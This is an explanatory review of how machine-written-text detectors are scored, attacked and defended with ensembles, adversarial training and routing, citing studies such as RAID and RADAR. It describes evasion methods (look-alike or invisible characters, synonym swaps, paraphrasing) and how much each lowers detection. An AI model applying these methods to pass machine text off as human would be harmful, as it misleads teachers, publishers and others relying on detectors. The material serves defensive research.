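# Ensembles, adversarial training and auxiliary tasks as defences for fake-text classifiers

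## How fake-text classifiers work, how they are attacked and how they are scored

A fake-text classifier, or detector, is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a given text. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another. "Fake" here means that the text's machine origin is hidden, whether or not its content is true. An accurate summary that a chatbot wrote and a student handed in as their own is therefore fake text, while a news story invented by a human reporter is not. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022), in *Machine Generated Text*, define their subject more widely, as natural-language text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which includes translation. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) point out in *RAID* that machine text is now often legitimate, so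 a verdict about origin is a weak guide to whether the text is harmful.

*84% of students use AI for homework* (DeJager, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of US public-school teachers of grades six to twelve, in which 43% used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. Publishers also use detectors. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commercial detector Pangram got credit for helping to sink a lucrative book deal and for exposing AI use at The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. Detectors also make mistakes that can harm writers. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), a prospective client ran ghostwriter Sally McGraw's writing sample through several detectors and told her they had marked it as machine-made, though she had written it herself. The client hired someone else, but said the detectors had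 not decided her choice.

### Two families of detector

Supervised detectors learn from labelled examples. A developer starts with a transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, that has already learned the general patterns of a language. The developer then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on texts labelled as human or machine-written. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, fine-tuned ModernBERT, a network with 149 million adjustable parameters, on news texts. Their corpus held 1,087 texts by people and 14,131 by thirteen language models, and they used 70% of it for training. The network takes in up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes the probability that the text is machine-written. Each wrong answer in training produces a penalty, which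 is larger when the network gave the wrong label a higher probability. Small changes to the parameters reduce this penalty, and the network thereby learns which features distinguish the two kinds of text without a developer specifying them.

The drawback is that such a detector works well only on text similar to what it was trained on. Dugan and colleagues tested one whose machine-written training examples all came from GPT-2, a 2019 model. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, it caught 96% of GPT-2's output but only 34% of GPT-4's.

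Zero-shot detectors need no labelled training texts. They run the text through a reference language model and measure how predictable it was, on the theory that people choose less predictable words than machines do. The simplest score, which *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) includes among its baselines, is the average log-likelihood of the tokens. Turn its sign around and it becomes log-perplexity:

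log PPL = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the reference model gave the token that came next. A low overall value means the text is predictable.

On its own this fails in an instructive way. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysics" seldom turn up together and the detector never gets to see the prompt that put them there. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second language model closely related to the first. At every position it also measures how improbable one model's predictions for the next token are according to the other. The average of these measurements, the log cross-perplexity, estimates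 how unpredictable a machine's own continuation would be at that point in that text. The score is a ratio:

B = log PPL / log cross-PPL

An odd topic raises the top and the bottom together, while a human choice of words mostly raises the top. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classed it as machine text. (Low means machine for Binoculars. In everything that follows, high means machine.)

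Zero-shot methods usually still need some data. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and *C-ReD* (2026), a Chinese-language benchmark, notes that these methods typically use labelled texts to calibrate their probabilities. Relying on predictability can also misclassify human writing, because a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to it, as the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explained to NPR. This may be why one detector labelled a passage from Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

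### What the attacker wants, knows and has to keep

Crothers and colleagues describe threat modelling as identifying potential adversaries, their capabilities and their objectives. Here, the attacker's objective is to change a machine-generated text so that the detector classifies it as human-written.

Attackers' capabilities vary much more. The weakest attacker knows nothing about the detector and gets one try, which is what Dugan and colleagues assume. A black-box attacker can submit texts, see the detector's outputs and try again. A white-box attacker has the detector's weights (its trained parameters) and can calculate which changes would lower the score. Teja and colleagues used white-box attacks to test the worst case. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or can query it, and designs the attack around it. A defence that holds against the weakest attacker may fail against the others,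 so every robustness figure needs to be reported with what the attacker knew.

The altered text also has to remain usable, because gibberish might get past a detector but would be useless to the attacker. In *Stumbling Blocks*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) therefore give each attack a "budget", a measure of how much it changes the text. They count altered characters for small edits, compare the meaning before and after for paraphrases, and measure the quality of the writing for attacks that change the content. A strong attack lowers detection a lot on a small budget.

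Teja and colleagues sort attacks by the size of the thing altered:

- Character-level attacks change spelling or symbols, as when "definitely" becomes "definately". Look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters belong here as well. They leave the page looking the same to a reader and change the tokens that reach the detector.
- Word-level attacks swap, drop, add or reorder words, as when "a big house" becomes "a large house".
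- Sentence-level attacks rephrase whole sentences or passages. "The council approved the budget on Monday" might become "On Monday the budget won the council's approval".

### From scores to error rates

A score turns into a verdict only when someone picks a threshold, and any text that reaches it counts as machine-written. Plain accuracy is a poor way to judge the result. The news corpus of Teja and colleagues has thirteen machine texts for every human one, so a program that called everything machine-written would be right 93% of the time on it, while accusing every single human writer. Researchers use other measures instead:

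- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags.
- TPR at 1% FPR, where TPR stands for true-positive rate, is the share of machine texts that the detector catches with the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts. In practice this threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of a sample of human texts.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
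- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked machine texts that the detector wrongly passes as human.

An invented example shows how they differ. A detector gives each of 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine texts a score between 0 and 1, then scores the machine texts again after an attack.

| Score | Human texts | Machine texts before the attack | Machine texts after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
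| Above 0.95 | 0 | 900 | 200 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Below 0.50 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.90 flags ten of the 1,000 human texts, an FPR of 1%. Before the attack, it also flags 900 of the 1,000 machine texts, so TPR at 1% FPR is 90%. AUROC is the share of all machine-human pairs in which the machine text scores higher. The top 900 machine texts each score higher than all 1,000 human texts, and the other 100 each score higher than 950. That gives 995,000 of the million pairs, an AUROC of 0.995.

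After the attack, the same threshold catches 200 machine texts, so TPR at 1% FPR has dropped from 90% to 20% and the ASR is 80%. The AUROC has hardly changed and, at 0.96, still suggests an excellent detector, even though four out of five attacked texts evade it. It stays high because the 200 highest-scoring machine texts still score above every human text, and the other 800 still score above 950 human texts each.

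The 800 disguised machine texts score lower than 50 of the human texts. This misorders only 4% of the pairs that the AUROC counts, but an operator who can tolerate only ten false accusations would miss all 800. An operator willing to falsely accuse 50 people could lower the threshold to 0.50 and catch all 1,000 machine texts. The share of accusations that are false also rises when most of the texts are human. If only 50 attacked machine texts were mixed with the 1,000 human ones, the 0.90 threshold would flag ten of them along with ten human texts, and half of the accusations would be false.

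A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most machine texts at a low FPR. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer called DeBERTa, which reached an AUROC of 0.919 before any attack but caught only 5.4% of machine texts at an FPR of 5%. At an FPR of 20%, it caught 99.6%. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, compared nine detectors, including Binoculars and RADAR, a supervised detector trained against a paraphrasing model. RADAR had the higher AUROC, 0.874 against 0.854, but at 1% FPR it caught 24% of machine texts while Binoculars caught 74%. An attack can also move the two measures in opposite directions. Paraphrasing raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935 but cut its catch rate from 74% to 68%.

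For this reason, Hans and colleagues argue that AUROC alone is inadequate, and they report catch rates at an FPR of 0.01%. Dugan and colleagues use an FPR of 5%, so the two papers' headline numbers are not directly comparable. Papers also define ASR differently. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) excludes texts that the detector missed before the attack, which would make the ASR in the invented example 700 out of 900, or 78%. Wang and colleagues use the term for nearly the opposite, the share of machine texts caught at a fixed FPR.

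### The RAID benchmark

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from RAID, a dataset that Dugan and colleagues built so that researchers could test detectors on the same texts. It starts from 14,971 human documents in eight domains: news, Wikipedia, paper abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poetry, books and reviews. Eleven language models wrote counterparts to these documents using up to four decoding strategies, which are rules for picking the next token. A model could always take the most likely token or draw at random from its predictions, in each case with or without a penalty for repetition. Dugan and colleagues then altered the results with eleven attacks, bringing the total to about 6.2 million texts. They withheld the labels for a tenth of the data, which serves as a hidden test set for a public leaderboard.

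Shill and Nandi ran their nine detectors on a sample from RAID and found that the damage depended heavily on the kind of attack. Invisible characters cut one supervised detector's catch rate at 1% FPR from 23% to zero, but this was easily undone. Normalisation (cleaning a text of look-alike letters, invisible characters and markup before scoring it) restored every detector to its earlier level. Swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms cut Binoculars from 74% to 30%, and no cleaning step can reverse that. The same swaps cut RADAR only from 24% to 16%. Shill and Nandi say supervised detectors lost little because they rely more on word choice and style than on token probabilities.

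RAID is in English, and its generators date from 2024 or earlier, so scores may differ on newer ones. Scores also depend on the mix of generators. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly but did worse than guessing on text sampled at random from MPT, an older model. That gap was larger than any produced by an attack on Binoculars.

Detectors can also fail without a deliberate attack. Liu, Li and Li (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of AI-Generated Text Detectors*, identify two other sources of difficulty, text unlike the training data and text that mixes human and machine writing. *TSM-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on the sort of writing that Wikipedia editors do with AI. Every detector exceeded 93% accuracy on generic text, but on most of the editing tasks supervised detectors averaged between 80% and 92%, and zero-shot detectors averaged 65% at best.

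### Three defences

Developers have tried three ways to make detectors harder to fool. An ensemble combines the scores or votes of several detectors, called its members, into one verdict. A second approach is to train on attacked text. Adversarial augmentation adds a fixed set of altered, correctly labelled texts to the training data, while adversarial training trains the detector against an attacker model that keeps updating during the same training. The third approach, an auxiliary task, has the detector also predict something else about the text, such as which generator wrote it or its subject domain, using the same encoder (the part of the network that turns text into numbers).

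The value of these defences depends on whether training on some attacks protects against held-out attacks, meaning kinds that were absent from the training data. It also depends on whether the members of an ensemble fail on different texts, so that one catches what another misses, and on how the defences affect human writers, who may well have run their work through a grammar checker before a detector scores it.

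## The case for combining several classifiers

Detectors of different kinds measure different things, so an attack that defeats one may have little effect on another. In Shill and Nandi's test, synonym swaps lowered Binoculars' detection rate by 44 points but RADAR's by only eight. In *EnsemJudge*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a starker contrast when they ran eighteen detectors on the same Chinese texts. They scored each by macro F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.33 for one that labels every text human. Small edits to the texts lowered Binoculars' score from 0.99 to 0.34, while a language model they had fine-tuned as a detector stayed above 0.99.

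People who favour ensembles argue that a change that hides one trace of machine writing may leave others. Swapping words for rarer synonyms makes a text less predictable, but it may leave the sentences just as even in length. A detector that measures predictability will miss the text, while one that measures style can still catch it. To fool both, an attacker has to hide every trace at once, which takes more changes and risks spoiling the text. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that no single method is likely to hold up on every kind of text, and that the most effective way to make detection reliable is to combine methods with different strengths.

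### Six ways to combine

Suppose three detectors read the same text. A supervised detector gives it a score of 0.40, a zero-shot detector 0.95 and a detector based on writing style 0.45. Each flags a text at 0.5 or above. The verdict depends on the rule that combines them:

- In a majority vote, also called hard voting, each member applies its own threshold and casts one vote. Two of the three vote "human", so the text passes.
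- Averaging, or soft voting, takes the mean of the scores, here 0.60, and flags the text. It keeps the zero-shot detector's near-certainty, which a vote throws away. The scores have to be on the same scale, so developers usually convert them to probabilities beforehand.
- Weighted averaging gives better members more say. With weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the result is 0.57. Developers choose the weights by testing them on labelled texts.
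- Stacking trains a second model that takes the members' scores as its input. If this is a logistic regression, it learns one weight per member plus a constant, adds everything up and converts the sum to a probability. A random forest, which polls many decision trees, can also learn from combinations, such as a high zero-shot score next to a low supervised one.
- Routing starts with the text itself. A program called a router judges what sort of text it is and passes it to a specialist, or gives the specialist's score the most weight.
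- "Flag if any member flags" needs only one vote, so the zero-shot detector's 0.95 is enough.

### What averaging gains

An average is steadier than the scores that go into it, and how much steadier depends on how far those scores move together. Suppose that the scores of k members each have variance s² (the mean squared distance from their own average) and that every pair has correlation r. A correlation of 1 means that two members' scores rise and fall in lockstep, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The variance of the sum is k variances of s² plus k(k−1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

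Variance of the average = [ks² + k(k−1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1−r)/k)

For five detectors, the variance of the average is 0.84s² when r is 0.8 and 0.36s² when r is 0.2. Adding detectors shrinks only the second term. Averaging a thousand detectors with a correlation of 0.8 still gives a variance of 0.80s², more than twice that of five detectors with a correlation of 0.2.

The effect on catch rates can be large. If human and machine texts both have bell-shaped score distributions with standard deviation s, and the machine texts average 3s higher, one detector catches 75% of machine texts at 1% FPR. Averaging five such detectors raises this to 83% if r is 0.8 and to 99.6% if r is 0.2. If an attack halves the gap for every member, the single detector catches 20%, the five similar detectors 25% and the five dissimilar ones 57%. Averaging narrows both distributions but does not restore the gap between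 them, so an attack that lowers every member's score by the same amount lowers the average by that amount too.

Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, use a more general formula, in which each member fᵢ has its own variance and its own weight wᵢ:

Variance = Σ wᵢ² Var(fᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼ Cov(fᵢ, fⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs where i ≠ j

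They argue that some set of weights will bring the ensemble's variance below that of every member, if the members are not perfectly correlated and rely on different types of information. That holds for equally noisy members but is too strong in general. If one member's standard deviation is twice another's and their correlation is 0.6, giving the noisier one any positive weight raises the variance above that of the less noisy member alone.

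Low correlation isn't useful if it makes the members too inaccurate. A member that scored texts at random would be uncorrelated with all the others but would detect nothing. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove that for many measures of error, an ensemble's expected error splits exactly into terms for bias, variance and diversity. They conclude that developers should balance the three instead of simply maximising diversity.

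### What voting gains, and what it costs human writers

Now take three detectors that each miss 20% of attacked texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones. Suppose that their errors are independent, meaning that a text that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the next. A majority vote misses an attacked text when two or three members miss it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of fake texts and wrongly flag 1% of human ones, and their errors are independent. If a text is flagged whenever any detector flags it, a fake escapes only when all three miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But a human text must also pass all three, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%, and about 30 in every 1,000 human writers are falsely accused instead of 10. A majority vote lowers the false positive rate to 0.03%.

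To bring the FPR of the "any member flags" rule back to 1%, each member needs an FPR a such that 1 − (1−a)³ = 0.01, which gives a = 0.334%. Each member's threshold then moves from the 99th percentile of human scores to roughly the 99.67th. Stricter members miss more machine texts, so the ensemble's miss rate rises above 0.8%. Under a majority vote, each member can have an FPR of 5.9% before the ensemble's FPR reaches 1%, and members miss fewer machine texts at that looser threshold.

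A fair comparison requires every rule to have the same overall FPR. Setting this rate requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed, and the table below again assumes bell curves of equal width and independent errors. It shows the share of attacked texts missed at 1% FPR. A "defeated" member scores attacked texts exactly as it scores human ones.

| Rule | No member defeated | One defeated | Two defeated |
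|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 20% | 99% | n/a |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 10% | 89% |
| Average | 0.1% | 9% | 69% |
| Any member flags | 3.4% | 10% | 32% |

Once the three rules are set to make equally many false accusations, "any member flags" goes from looking the best to being the weakest when every member works. It has an advantage only when the attacker has beaten most of the ensemble. The table also shows the most favourable case for ensembles, in which an attacker who beats one of three detectors gets about 10% of texts through, compared with 99% for one who beats a lone detector.

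This benefit disappears if the members miss the same texts. If the same 20% of attacked texts fool all three, the majority vote and "any member flags" both miss 20%, which is no better than a single detector. The extra detectors can still do harm, because if false alarms remain independent, "any member flags" still wrongly flags 2.97% of human writers. Partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. If half of each member's misses are texts that fool all three and the rest are independent, "any member flags" misses 10.1% at the original thresholds instead of 0.8%. Predicting how much a real ensemble will help therefore requires measuring how much its members' errors overlap under attack.

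Voting also needs members that are right more often than not. If three independent members each miss 60% of machine texts, a majority vote misses 65%. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a majority vote of fourteen detectors on 32,000 unattacked texts, half written by people and half by language models such as ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eleven of the fourteen missed more than half of the machine texts. The vote caught 37% of them, while the most accurate member, DetectGPT, caught 63%. Overall accuracy was 60.4% for the vote and 61.8% for DetectGPT. Adding learned weights lowered the vote's accuracy to 59.7%.

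Those catch rates make DetectGPT look better than it is. The published precision figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 40% of human texts, compared with about 16% for the vote. A different threshold might have improved the vote's results, but no threshold would make a dependable detector out of members this weak. Li and colleagues' own method, which estimates how likely each pattern of votes is for human and for machine texts, reached only 62.0%.

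### Stacked and weighted ensembles

Nguyen, Naing and Joshi (2023) describe an early test of stacking in *Stacking the Odds*, their entry to the 2023 shared task of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA), a contest in telling human from machine text. They stacked four transformers (ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and XLNet). They ran every text through each transformer and kept the list of numbers that summarises the whole text. For each transformer, they trained a single layer to turn these numbers into a prediction. They then trained a logistic regression on the four predictions together.

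The stacked ensemble correctly classified 96.9% of 1,800 texts held out from the contest's 18,000 training texts. RoBERTa, its best member, got 95.7%, a difference of about 22 texts. The ensemble scored 95.6% on the official test set, but no scores are given there for its members. The texts covered an unusually narrow range, averaging about 35 words and consisting largely of legal language.

The stack may have performed worse because its logistic regression learned from predictions that the members had made on their own training texts, where they look more reliable than they are. Developers usually train this second model on texts that the members have not seen. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the stack under attack because they considered that outside the task's scope. They noted earlier work in which misspellings easily fooled a RoBERTa detector, and they suggested adding members that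 are not transformers.

Two years later, Kristanto and colleagues built an ensemble with that kind of variety. One member is a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Another makes 20 slightly altered versions of the text and uses a reference language model to measure how much less probable they are than the original. Machine text tends to be at a local peak of probability, so small changes usually make it less probable. The third is a random forest that uses five features of style, including vocabulary diversity and variation in sentence length.

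A weighted average combines the three. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The set of all such weights is called a simplex, hence the paper's title. Kristanto and colleagues tried all 231 combinations in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best F1 on a validation set. The best weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the probability test and 0.15 for style. Using logistic regression instead gave no consistent advantage and sometimes overfitted the validation texts.

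The system was trained on text from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, then tested on text from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus and on 1,000 texts rewritten by a paraphrasing model. Its accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 92.5% for an unweighted average of the same detectors and 89.2% for RoBERTa alone. Removing any one detector lowered accuracy by two to five points. Combining unlike detectors therefore accounted for 3.3 points of the improvement over RoBERTa, and choosing the weights carefully added another 1.7.

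The ensemble's largest gain was on the paraphrased texts, where it was right 87.3% of the time. Kristanto and colleagues give the improvement as 14.2 points, which is the margin over RoBERTa. The margin over the probability test, which did better than RoBERTa on these texts, is 11.8 points. The results are also slightly inconsistent, because the accuracies for the three kinds of machine text in the test set average 90.6%, while the paper gives the share of machine texts caught as 93.1%. The test covered only new generators and one paraphraser, which did not adapt to the ensemble.

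Shportko and Verbitsky (2026), in *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods*, got a much less encouraging result from a similar mix. They used a random forest to stack RoBERTa, Binoculars and five features of style, and tested all seven possible combinations before and after a commercial tool had paraphrased the machine texts. These are their F1 scores:

| Members | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
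|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.750 | 0.553 |
| RoBERTa | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Style features | 0.721 | 0.668 |
| All three | 0.806 | 0.672 |

The full stack was the best combination in both columns, but its lead over the best single member shrank from nearly five points to less than half a point, far too small a gap to be meaningful with only 201 paraphrased texts. Stacking Binoculars with RoBERTa scored 0.577 after the attack, worse than RoBERTa alone at 0.659. A stack learns from its training texts how much weight to give each member. If those texts are clean, it will keep giving weight to a member that an attack has disabled.

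### Routing texts to specialists

Fixed weights are a compromise, since a detector that is excellent on recipes may be poor on news. Tripathi, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Gating Ensemble Networks for AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained ten detectors, each on one domain, and a router that estimates which domain a text comes from. The system averages the scores of the detectors for the two most likely domains, weighted by the router's probabilities. On the benchmark that supplied the training domains, routing reached an AUROC of 0.976, while an equal average of the same ten detectors reached 0.959 and fixed learned weights reached 0.917. On the unattacked part of RAID, the figures were 0.958, 0.927 and 0.920.

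Routing fails when no specialist fits the text. On dialogue summaries, a domain absent from training, the routed ensemble had an AUROC of 0.456, which is worse than guessing. Tripathi and colleagues did not test the ensemble on attacked texts.

In *Mixture of Detectors*, Lekkala, Annepaka and colleagues (2025) tried a more compact design. A single transformer summarises the text as a list of numbers. A small gating network uses this summary to give a score to each "expert", a small classifier that works from the same summary. The hard version uses only the expert with the highest score. The soft version averages the outputs of all the experts, weighted by their gating scores.

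They tested the design on a harder task than detection, identifying whether a text came from a person or from a model made by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Meta. Routing lowered accuracy. The best routed version was right 91.2% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the same transformer with ordinary fine-tuning and 94.6% for another transformer, ModernBERT. Adding experts to the soft version also lowered accuracy, from 92.7% with one expert to 91.7% with three and 91.2% with six.

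Differences between the two designs may explain the results. Tripathi and colleagues trained a separate specialist network for each domain and trained the router on domain labels. Lekkala and colleagues' experts all depend on one encoder and had to learn their own specialities. Sharing an encoder also weakens the case for routing as a defence, because a change to the text that distorts the encoder's summary affects every expert at once. Lekkala and colleagues do include attacked texts, but they test only ordinary, unrouted transformers on them, so their paper provides no evidence on whether routing helps against an attack.

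There is some evidence from other studies. *DEER* (2025) describes another routed mixture of experts, whose F1 averaged 2.41 points above the best rival's after random-looking edits such as repeated, deleted or replaced tokens. Wang, Ren and colleagues combined their eighteen Chinese-text detectors into a system that also faced attacks, and it won the contest they had entered. The system groups texts by simple features such as length, and each group has its own voting weights. Each detector votes +1 for machine or −1 for human, and the sign of the weighted sum decides the label. For very short texts, a larger language model also contributes to the decision.

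| Texts | Best single member (macro F1) | Ensemble (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Human and machine text mixed | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Small edits | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Paraphrased | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Shortest texts | 0.947 | 0.959 |

The best member in all of the first four rows is a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5. On texts of ordinary length it holds 400 of the 1,130 votes, so the other members can overrule it only if more than three quarters of their combined weight goes against it. Most of the ensemble's robustness there therefore comes from that one detector. The ensemble did bring a gain on paraphrased text, however, where it cut the distance to a perfect score by about two thirds. On the shortest texts, the best member was a different version of Qwen2.5, trained on short passages. The ordinary version scored only 0.454 on them, so an operator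 who had deployed it alone would have done very badly.

### Using disagreement to spot an attack

If an attack fools one member of an ensemble but not the others, their disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021), in *SEPP*, built a defence on this idea. Their classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and news stories by topic, rather than detecting fake text. In one negative review, replacing two words with synonyms cut the probability that a simple neural network gave to "negative" from 0.87 to 0.32. Four other classifiers still gave "negative" a probability between 0.67 and 0.89 for the same altered review.

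SEPP (similarity estimation of predicted probabilities) turns such gaps into a correction:

1. For each member, it takes the label that the member chose and measures how far the others' probabilities for that label differ from the member's own. It also counts how many of the others chose a different label.
2. A small neural network uses these numbers to work out which member the attacker probably targeted.
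3. Another small network judges whether that member has misread the text.
4. If so, the average of the other members replaces its answer.

For the altered review, the average of the other four is 0.78 for "negative", which restores the right label.

In tests by Nguyen-Son and colleagues, word swaps cut the simple network's accuracy on film reviews from 88.9% to 22.9%, and SEPP raised it to 94.0%. Retraining the network on attacked reviews gave 89.6%, but a plain average of the five classifiers reached 92.6%. SEPP beat this average in all four main tests when it had trained only on attacks on the member under attack. When its training also included attacks on another member, it beat the average in the two tests on film reviews but did worse in the two on news. When it had trained only on attacks on a different member, the average did better in three of the four tests, by up to 4.4 points.

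Both methods did much worse on a set of short film-review sentences. The attacks targeted BERT, another transformer, and cut its accuracy to between 2% and 15%. Averaging six classifiers raised accuracy to between 55% and 69%, and SEPP raised it to between 56% and 73%, but both had been at least 87% accurate on the unaltered sentences. The changes meant for BERT also misled other members of the ensemble, and four of the six were BERT itself or close relatives of it. The experiments also favoured the ensembles, because the attacker chose changes to fool a single member and ignored the others.

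## The case for training on attacked text

Training on attacked text changes the detector itself, whereas an ensemble leaves each of its members as easy to fool as before. People who favour this approach argue that attackers can easily remove some traces of machine writing but not others, so a detector trained on strong attacks learns to rely on the traces that survive.

Suppose, for example, that 95% of machine texts and 5% of human texts contain certain words, and that 80% of machine texts and 10% of human texts have unusually even sentence lengths. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, a detector that could use only one of these traces would have an error rate of 5% with the words and 15% with sentence length, so it would do best with the words. Suppose an attack then replaces the words, so that only 5% of attacked texts still contain them. If half of the machine texts in the training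 data have been attacked, the error rate rises to 27.5% for the words but stays at 15% for sentence length. A detector trained on this data would therefore use sentence length, and would catch 80% of attacked texts instead of 5%.

The new detector catches only 80% of unaltered machine texts, compared with 95% for the old one, and it wrongly flags 10% of human texts instead of 5%. A real network combines many traces and may lose much less accuracy than this, or none.

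### The min-max objective

Adversarial training has a standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for the detector's parameters, h for a human text and m for a machine text. A(m) is the set of altered versions of m that an attacker could produce within a given budget, including m itself. The training penalty is ℓ, and the right label is 0 for human texts and 1 for machine texts. The developer looks for

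min over θ of { E[ℓ(θ, h, 0)] + E[max over m′ ∈ A(m) of ℓ(θ, m′, 1)] }

where E is the average over all texts of that kind. For each machine text, the attacker picks the altered version with the largest penalty. Training then picks the parameters that make the average of these worst cases, plus the average penalty on human texts, as small as possible. The attacker alters only machine texts because, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, point out, nobody evading a detector needs to change its verdict on human writing.

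Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. If 20 words in a text each had five acceptable substitutes, the text would have 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 million billion. Developers instead use a program that searches for a damaging version but may not find the worst one. The protection is only as broad as this search. If the program only swaps words, the detector will never be trained on paraphrases, even if A(m) contains thousands of them.

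### Fixed attacks and moving attacks

Adversarial augmentation is the simple way to approximate the maximum, since the developer runs the attacks only once, before training starts. The attacked texts need no manual labelling, because the developer knows where they came from, and the rest of the training stays the same. The developer can also add texts that a language model wrote to be hard to detect. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a RoBERTa detector on such texts raised its AUROC on other data by an average of 4.60%. The same texts lowered the AUROC of existing detectors by an average of 8.13%.

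A detector soon learns little more from a fixed set of attacked texts. Suppose it gives one of them a 0.10 probability of being machine-written. The usual penalty, −log p, is then 2.30, and the correction to the detector's output is proportional to 1 − p, or 0.90. After some training, the detector gives the same text a probability of 0.95. The penalty and 1 − p are now both about 0.05, so the correction is 18 times smaller. The detector may have learned a lasting trace of machine writing or a quirk of those texts, and further training on them does little to separate the two.

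In adversarial training, once the detector has learned to catch one set of altered texts, the attacker produces others that it still misses. If a new version of the text scores 0.30, the correction goes back up to 0.70. A quirk that helped only with the old versions no longer helps, so the detector has to find something that the old and new versions share.

### RADAR: a paraphraser against a detector

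By their own account, Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, were the first to train a detector of AI text against a paraphrasing model. They took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data, such as images, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Their training runs as a loop:

1. **Data preparation.** Hu and colleagues collected 160,000 human documents from the web. A language model then wrote a continuation of each document from its first 30 tokens, up to a limit of 200 tokens. This model stays the same throughout.
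2. **Paraphraser update.** A second language model, T5-large, rewrites the machine texts. The detector scores each rewrite, and the paraphraser's reward is the probability that the detector gives to "human". A reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation makes word choices that earned an above-average reward more likely, while limiting how far one update can shift them. A further term encourages variety in the rewrites.
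3. **Detector update.** The detector, which starts as RoBERTa-large, trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the new rewrites.
4. **Validation.** Hu and colleagues measure the detector's AUROC on separate documents. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until it stops improving, and keep the best version.

Write D(x) for the probability that the detector gives to "machine", and G(m) for the paraphraser's rewrite of the machine text m. The paraphraser's reward is 1 − D(G(m)), and the detector's loss is

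−E[log(1 − D(h))] − λE[log D(m)] − λE[log D(G(m))]

Each human text comes with two machine texts, an original and its rewrite, so Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 to balance the two classes. If the detector gives a rewrite a 0.2 probability of being machine-written, the paraphraser's reward is 0.8 and the rewrite adds 0.80 to the detector's loss. If the probability rises to 0.9, the reward falls to 0.1 and the added loss to 0.05.

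This reward does not measure whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original, so the paraphraser could in principle learn to produce useless text that fools the detector. To check for this, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare the trained paraphrasers' rewrites of 100 documents with those of the untrained T5-large. It rated the trained paraphrasers' rewrites higher.

They ran the whole procedure for eight language models and tested the detectors on news, Wikipedia passages, stories and essays by non-native speakers of English. These are the average AUROC scores:

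| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased by RADAR's own paraphraser | Paraphrased by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log rank (zero-shot) | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy (zero-shot) | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

The last column matters most because GPT-3.5-Turbo was not used in training. RADAR scored the same on that model's paraphrases as on unaltered text, while OpenAI's detector lost 27 points. The 31.64% gain that Hu and colleagues report over the next-best detector is relative; the absolute gap is 0.206. That next-best detector, entropy, did worse than guessing on unaltered text. RADAR also held up under repeated paraphrasing of news texts.

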